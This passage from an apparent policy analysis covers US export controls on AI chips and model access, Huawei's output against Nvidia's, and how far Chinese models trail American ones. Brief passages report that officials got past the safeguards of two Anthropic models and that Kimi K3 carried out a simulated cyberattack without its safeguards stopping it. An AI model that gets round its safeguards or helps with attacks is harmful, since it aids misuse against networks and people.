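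The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement and creates no treaty obligations. Signatories agree to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They aim to depend less on vulnerable supply chains, expand production in trusted countries, and encourage companies to invest in other signatories' economies. In practice, much of this means relying less on China.

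Pax Silica has no control list, unlike Wassenaar, and does not oblige its members to refuse a sale to anyone. ITIF describes its activities as new agreements, investment initiatives and ways to cooperate on supply. Pax Silica's members mainly want to secure their own supplies, whereas a supplier group exists to restrict what others can obtain from its members.

The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, when Sjoerdsma did so in Washington. The European Commission joined the same day, and the Dutch government said it had waited to act with its European partners. Sjoerdsma had made the trip mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped looking like a reliable technology partner would convince Congress that the existing limits on ASML were sufficient.

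This makes it hard to call Pax Silica a cartel. A cartel of chip technology holders would need ASML's cooperation more than any other company's, yet the Dutch government joined while defending ASML's right to keep selling to China. Cartels also hold down supply, whereas Pax Silica's members want to produce more minerals and chips. Its growth from seven signatories to 25 in eight months does not suggest a closed club either, although China could hardly join a group created to reduce dependence on it.

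The cartel charge is stronger when applied to what the members buy. Exclusion, in Salop's sense, can work by reducing a competitor's revenues. If 25 signatories steered their orders for minerals and chips towards one another, Chinese producers would lose customers, and some might never grow large enough to compete on price. Buyers in the member countries would also pay more, because they would be passing over cheaper goods. Such an arrangement would resemble a boycott or a preferential trade bloc more than a cartel of sellers. There is little sign so far that Pax Silica has redirected enough trade to exclude Chinese producers in this way.

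The members also have good reason to want a second supplier, even at a higher price. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch-based company, and carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks.

Pax Silica's members could still use it to agree on export controls, because it brings together most of the important producers without Russia or China, but they had not done so by the autumn of 2026. If it had brought the Dutch and Japanese rules into line with the American ones, Congress would have had little need for the MATCH Act, which mainly targets companies in two countries that have signed the declaration.

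## American licensing of AI chips worldwide

A Chinese company that cannot get the best chipmaking machines can still try to buy finished chips, or rent them in another country. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, so the United States can restrict them without forming a supplier group. It claims authority over these chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because the factory uses American technology. The United States is exercising extraterritorial control on a much larger scale than in the pipeline dispute of 1982, and other governments have no vote on it.

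American policy has changed direction several times since 2022. Officials have refused China the best chips, drawn up quotas for most of the world and then abandoned them, offered China some of the restricted chips in return for a share of the price, and begun to license the rental of chips abroad.

### How officials measure a chip

American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from looking twice as powerful when its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers.

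The first limits on finished AI chips took effect in October 2022. Exports to China needed a licence if a chip scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992, met both thresholds. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but slower connections.

In October 2023 American officials dropped the test of connection speed and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that designers could not avoid the limit by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. They also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, partly because middlemen there might resell chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its total performance score of about 2,370 was just under the licensing threshold of 2,400, but its fast memory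 made it good at running trained AI models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and its new controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, much as the 1995 supercomputer rules had sorted them into four groups.

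| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and 14 other allies | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and most other countries | Capped |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

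Large data-centre companies could get more chips by applying for approved status, which required them to meet security standards. An approved company from the top tier could build in the middle tier without its chips counting towards any country's cap, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

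An approved American cloud firm that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than all of Malaysia's unapproved companies together could import in three years under the country's cap. A Malaysian company could also apply for approval, but under a separate limit, which would have reached about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027. A foreign company that met the safeguards could therefore get far more chips than its country's basic cap allowed, but still only up to a limit.

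According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule officially aimed to create a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. Officials could not watch every buyer in more than a hundred countries, but a cap for each country limited how many chips could leak through it. They also worried that cheap energy and government money would draw the largest data centres to places such as the Gulf, where the United States would find it harder to protect powerful models from theft.

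Nvidia accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" under the guise of a measure against China. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers, and an Oracle executive predicted great harm to the American technology industry. These companies stood to lose sales, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat, but their opposition makes it unlikely that the rule was simply a favour to them. The middle-tier caps also applied to 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, an American military ally. The European Commission objected that selling chips to the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

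The caps on countries such as Poland and Switzerland are hard to explain by any danger from their governments, and the percentage limits are even harder. Seventy thousand chips in Malaysia can do the same things whether their owner has a million chips or 100,000, but the rule would have allowed them in the first case and forbidden them in the second. Such a limit preserves the American share of the world's computing power. Defenders could answer that the share also matters for security, because a stolen or misused data centre is more dangerous if nobody has a much bigger one. That argument would justify holding back almost any country's AI industry, much as the American idea of a Soviet "war economy" could justify withholding almost any useful product.

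The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Trump was in the Gulf that week promoting deals to send large numbers of American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose chip imports the rule would have capped. The administration promised a replacement but described it only vaguely, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026.

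### Selling to China for a share of the price

In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. They relented in July. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

In December he went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 per cent share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit, and faster memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed, which excluded Nvidia's newest chips. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and sellers had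 to check that customers had adequate security and would not put the chips to military use. Sellers also had to show that American customers would not go short, and could ship to China no more than half the quantity of each product that they sold in the United States.

The fee was legally awkward because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging for licence applications. The administration instead used an import tariff for the H200. A chip made in Taiwan would enter the United States for testing, incur a 25 per cent tariff and then be shipped to China.

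If an H200 would help the Chinese army design weapons, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid the US Treasury a fee. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The January 2026 terms included safeguards, such as checks on customers, but these would work equally well without the fee, so the fee needs some other justification.

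A 25 per cent fee on revenue might raise the costs of Chinese AI developers, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, but simple arithmetic suggests that this effect would be small. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make, and the seller, facing a straight-line demand curve, finds it most profitable to charge $30,000. The fee changes the most profitable price by as much as an increase in the production cost to $8,000 ÷ 0.75, or $10,667, would. On a straight-line demand curve, the seller passes on half of the increase, so the price rises by about $1,330, or just over 4 per cent. The government collects about $7,800 per chip, most of it from the seller's profit.

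The fee therefore looks more like a tax on Nvidia than a measure against Chinese companies. It also gives the US Treasury a reason to want more sales to China, the opposite of what one would expect from a nonproliferation policy or a cartel that keeps out competitors.

In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another reason for selling. He said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips for itself. The policy was partly meant to take customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. An established company may similarly keep a new competitor small by supplying the competitor's customers. Lutnick's argument also has a security side, because a China that depends on American chips is easier to cut off later, but this works only if China remains a customer. The limit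 on sales relative to American purchases also protects an American lead, and has no obvious connection with how many chips a weapons laboratory would need.

### Renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and let engineers in China use them, as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia. Selling the same chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary required a licence. Washington issued guidance on such subsidiaries in June 2026, and Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026)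 reported that lawyers thought it mostly clarified existing rules.

Much of South-East Asia's data-centre boom depended on this trade. No public record of tenants exists, but the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent.

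The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on 16 November 2026, and they took effect three days later. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau normally writes export controls.

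Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, which score 15,800 each. Newer chips score much higher, so a few hundred would be enough to exceed the limit. The limit applies to the total across data centres that are linked to work as one. An operator who buys chips for other customers and later starts renting this much computing power to a Chinese company also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

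The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and argues that controlling chip rental is "a logical extension" of controlling sales. The argument is convincing up to a point, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the company owns.

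However, the limit is low compared with the computing power needed to train the most powerful models. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights began at models that took 10²⁶ operations to train. Working with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many. Garcia Herrero writes that the limit covers almost any AI data centre. A higher limit would have been easy to evade, since a company could rent a moderate amount of computing power from each of many operators. Another reason for a low limit is that even a few hundred chips can run a finished model for many users. But a limit this low also covers companies with no prospect of training a dangerous model.

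Whether the rule requires a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese arms manufacturer both need one, while a similar company based in Vietnam does not. Officials will judge applications case by case, so a harmless Chinese customer might still get access. They also exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, saying that these pose less of a threat. The exemption is some evidence against a commercial motive, because Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have competed most successfully with American ones in recommendation systems.

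Politics affected the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after the disclosure of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department was under pressure to show it was not ignoring smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and Reuters noted that he often threatened China with technology restrictions before such meetings. A control used for bargaining may still have a good security purpose, but giving it up for a trade concession would suggest that the danger was not the main concern.

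### The exemption for American companies

The same rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Officials describe these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Officials may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for these countries if they meet its reporting conditions. They must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

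Even with the exemption, an American company needs a licence, like any other operator, to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers from Malaysia. However, the restriction on rental works through exports to overseas data centres, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company might still be able to rent from a data centre there. American authorities could watch such a customer more closely, but the American operator would get the business.

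There is a reasonable security argument for treating American companies differently in the five countries. American investigators can demand their records, prosecutors can charge their executives, and a company such as Microsoft would risk its whole business by passing chips to a smuggler. A new company in Singapore with hidden owners may have much less to lose. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres around the region. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that on 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist. Officials saw a "significant risk" that some of them would divert chips to unauthorised users.

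But a company's nationality is a crude guide to whether it will obey the rules. Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations about servers also involves Super Micro, an American supplier, and American authorities are looking into it. A long-established telecoms company in Singapore or a Japanese cloud provider might be at least as trustworthy as a new American firm, yet only the American firm is exempt from the licence requirement.

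*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a "two-tier operating environment" under the rules, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one each want to build a data centre in Johor, the hub of Malaysia's data-centre industry, to serve only Malaysian banks. If both keep good records, they pose the same risk of helping China. Yet the American company can order its chips and report afterwards, while the Malaysian one has to wait for an official in Washington to decide on its licence.

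The delay could be costly. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with no clear way to comply with American rules could have trouble getting funding. A customer choosing between the two data centres would also have reason to prefer the one that did not need a licence for its next delivery. The licence requirement resembles the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's theory, which costs the leading company almost nothing but costs other companies a lot. Nobody has shown that American cloud companies asked for the exemption, though they would benefit from it either way.

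The government could address most of the security concerns with an exemption based on conduct, open to any operator that disclosed its owners, allowed inspections and filed the same monthly reports. The Diffusion Rule had offered middle-tier companies a similar route through approved status, although it capped them. A Singapore company would not qualify for the current exemption, even if it did everything Microsoft does. Singapore seems to want a route based on conduct. Its ministers are discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

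It is too early to know how much business will move to American companies. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the country has a lot at stake. Garcia Herrero expects China-linked operators to lose most, because their main tenants now need licences and the American exemption does not cover them. One sign to watch, she says, is whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. American private equity firms could lose money too. By her count, they own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators and are considering selling them, and the new rule could lower the price.

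Some of the computing power may go to American users. The head of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing capacity, said that data centres in Asia were trying to sell Americans capacity meant for Chinese customers (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, citing Bloomberg). The company's index shows the rent for a B300, a top Nvidia chip, falling from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. If the fall continued, American AI developers would pay less for computing power because their Chinese competitors could not bid for it.

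The evidence for this is weak. The rent fell over less than a month, and the figures come from a company that hopes to trade the spare capacity. The rent was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, and new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so chips remained scarce.

### Access to finished models

A company that can neither buy nor rent chips may still be able to use a finished AI model over the internet. In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted this too. The American developer Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to them after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported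 that Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

About two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American companies. The concern was that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls and that both models would return.

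The June order fits the nonproliferation account better than most chip rules do. It followed concern about what two particular models could do, and it blocked access from allied countries as well as from China. It also took a leading American company's newest products off the market. American companies regained access first, but only a few days before others, which was too short a lead to give them much commercial advantage.

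The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's licensing category for model weights. Washington now has stricter licensing for the computing power that Chinese companies use to train models, but it no longer has that control on exports of American developers' finished models.

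## What the chip controls have done to challengers

Four years after the first American limits on AI chips, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. The controls probably explain much of the chip shortage, but their effect on models is harder to establish. They have also held back data-centre builders in countries they did not target.

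### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the end of the error range most favourable to Huawei.

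The estimate is based on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would supply. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. About 750,000 of Huawei's chips use a slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Most of these are an older model that has more computing power per chip, so they provide roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year. The stockpile is due to run out in 2026.

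If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer does. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

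These comparisons are on paper, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is less mature. Huawei partly makes up for its weak chips by linking 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. The figures also don't measure the gap between the two countries, because other Chinese companies make AI chips and Nvidia sells to much of the world.

### The data centre at Horinger

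The gap can also be estimated from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings.

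Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

The same research gives a rough idea of how much inferior chips add to the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capital cost of that site, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates $35.8 billion for 1.11 million H100-equivalents in Tennessee, or about $32,000 each. Horinger also uses about two and a half times as much power for the same amount of computing. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts higher costs like these for a rival that has to use worse equipment. But Huawei would probably fill its own data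 centre with its own chips even if it could buy Nvidia's, so the controls may not be responsible for the whole difference.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also use foreign chips. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the MATCH Act, estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents from all sources, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade publication. About 24 per cent of this capacity was rented in foreign data centres and 22 per cent came from smuggled chips, according to 정's article on the same study, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026).

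Evasion and legal rental together nearly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies, which would otherwise have been about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Each source supplied roughly a million, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Rental was also growing quickly, and before Washington restricted it in November, the institute expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

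Smugglers don't publish their sales and rental contracts are private, so these figures are less reliable than the estimates of Huawei's production. The institute also wants tighter controls, and a high estimate of the leakage supports its case. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes the more basic point that American officials cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

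### How far the models trail

Estimates of the gap in models vary mainly with the tests used. The most useful come from Epoch AI, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026). Some cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese.

| Models compared with the American frontier | Source | Gap |
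|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, on tests DeepSeek chose | CAISI | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, on the government's tests | CAISI | 8 months |

For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a public proprietary model reached the same score on a common index and the day the open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. This gap grows every day until the next good open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The measure also excludes models that American companies have built but not released.

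The government's testers used a method from school examinations. They assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimated both from the results. On their scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4, released the same week, scored 800. This means GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. An eight-month gap can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

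Some of the government's tests were private, which probably explains part of the disagreement with DeepSeek's own results. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Whether Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, matched the leading American models depended on the task. When it came out in July 2026, it beat them at designing web pages and other software that users see, and the news site Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps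 in a simulated attack on a company network, on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

This is not very reassuring for nonproliferation. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then released the weights, which nobody can withdraw. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the controls slowed the spread of this capability at all, they delayed it by months, and the delay has been getting shorter.

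### Why the gap in models is smaller

According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress found that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power as China for training AI, but that Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 16-fold gap equals about two years of growth, so Chinese developers are doing much better than one would expect from their chips alone.

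AI developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train their best models, so a shortage may limit how many people a company can serve before it lowers the company's best test score. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that America's larger stock of chips would still matter a great deal for its economy.

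Catching up also takes less computing power than leading, because methods improve and spread. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released the next January. Moonshot's model scored almost as well, 148 against 150, with about an eleventh of the computing power. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

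Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chip controls have little effect on this practice. A White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. The Chinese government rejects such accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation more aggressively in September. In October, researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated that the gap, then three to six months, could widen to nine months if they lost access to American models' answers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter relaying a report in The Information.

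Some of the best Chinese models were trained on American chips. Parekh writes that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital for training Kimi K3. Strict controls would have denied Moonshot the chips it used to close much of the gap between Chinese and American models, so the small gap doesn't show that such controls would fail.

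### Replacing Nvidia

Chinese chips are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. Hours after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that all its large Ascend systems could run it, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. DeepSeek expected to lower its price further as Huawei made more chips, Fortune (2026) reported. In earlier tests by DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 910C ran finished models at about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, according to Tom's Hardware.

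Training has been harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed an earlier DeepSeek model. Since then, a team led by Huawei has said it used at least 1,000 Ascend chips for the last stage of training a very large DeepSeek model, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei also says it did the main training of a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own chips, as reported in Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). So Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia, but doing so is harder, and Epoch AI expects them to use Western chips whenever they can get them.

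The Chinese government has blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei a protected home market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to take almost all of that market. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that capital spending on AI in China will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, though this is the whole industry's spending, not only the state's.

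Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China altogether, according to Parekh. It has lost a very large market, partly because of Beijing's restrictions, but it may have lost less revenue than one would expect. Buyers were waiting months for its best chips, so much of what it could not sell in China probably went to customers elsewhere, many of them American. American AI developers could therefore benefit without Washington arranging it.

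Lind and Mastanduno's history of COCOM stressed how badly Soviet factories used foreign machines, but they think China is much better at absorbing technology. The record of Chinese AI developers supports this view. Moonshot and DeepSeek have built strong models with limited chips, and Huawei redesigned its chips to suit the memory it could get. But this skill helps less when a company cannot obtain the technology, and no Chinese company has yet built a replacement for ASML's best machines.

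Supporters argue that the controls would work better if officials enforced them. The United States had only eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to 정. The first effects of the November rule give this argument some support. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It reportedly expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign data centres. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has had trouble finishing a model planned for November. These are early reports about companies that would benefit if the rule were relaxed, so they may exaggerate the damage.

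The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with the more recent production estimates, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's output that year. The conclusion that Huawei will stay far behind for several years does not depend on this claim.

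### The course nobody can observe

The controls may have held back China's AI developers while helping its chipmakers, though no one can observe the same years without them to be sure. If there had been no controls, Chinese AI companies would surely have bought more Nvidia chips and might have trained better models. But Huawei would have had fewer customers, and Chinese memory makers would have had less reason to hurry.

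Comparing models from before and after the controls does not isolate their effect. The lag of Chinese models in Epoch AI's series has varied between four and 14 months, but the series starts in 2023, after the first limits on finished AI chips. Methods, spending and the number of Chinese developers have also changed since then.

A crude comparison of spending suggests that China would have had far fewer chips than the United States even without controls. Rhodium Group puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. If a dollar bought the same computing power in both countries, the United States would have five to seven times as much, but the Institute for Progress estimates a 16-fold lead in training. This implies that China gets roughly a third to a half as much computing per dollar, which is close to the difference in cost between Horinger and Colossus 2. The match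 may be partly luck, since the spending figures cover one year and the chips were accumulated over several. However, without controls Chinese companies might have spent more, because they could have bought better chips.

American open-weight developers provide another comparison, because they can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford. According to Raschka, their best model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Plentiful chips are evidently not enough to produce a leading model. But the strongest American developers keep their weights private, so this compares China's best developers with second-tier American ones.

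Other studies estimate the effects of changing the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, these exports would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year and would add about two-thirds to China's estimated total. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares strict enforcement with making deals with Beijing. Such studies can show how many chips a policy change would involve, but the effect on models depends on assumptions about how well developers would use them.

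The November rule may allow a better test. Moonshot relied heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers have more chips at home. If Moonshot falls behind them after February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences, the loss of rented chips will be a likely reason. But the crackdown on distillation started only two months before the rule, so their effects would be easy to confuse.

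### Countries that are not targets

The clearest effects outside China have been in South-East Asia. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand after the November rule, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 정. This delayed access for every buyer there, whether or not it had Chinese customers. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied computing power to China's Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

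박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for existing and new data centres in the region. Washington wanted to remove the Chinese part of that demand, but it also helped pay for data centres that local companies could use. Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, which might reassure American officials, but Malaysian operators would still need licences that American-owned ones do not. Brazil is in the same position, although there is less evidence so far of cancelled projects there.

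Gulf states need Washington's approval to buy chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both have the money and energy for very large data centres, so the main limit on their growth is how many chips American officials will license. Their governments have negotiated for chips directly with the White House, which smaller countries can rarely do.

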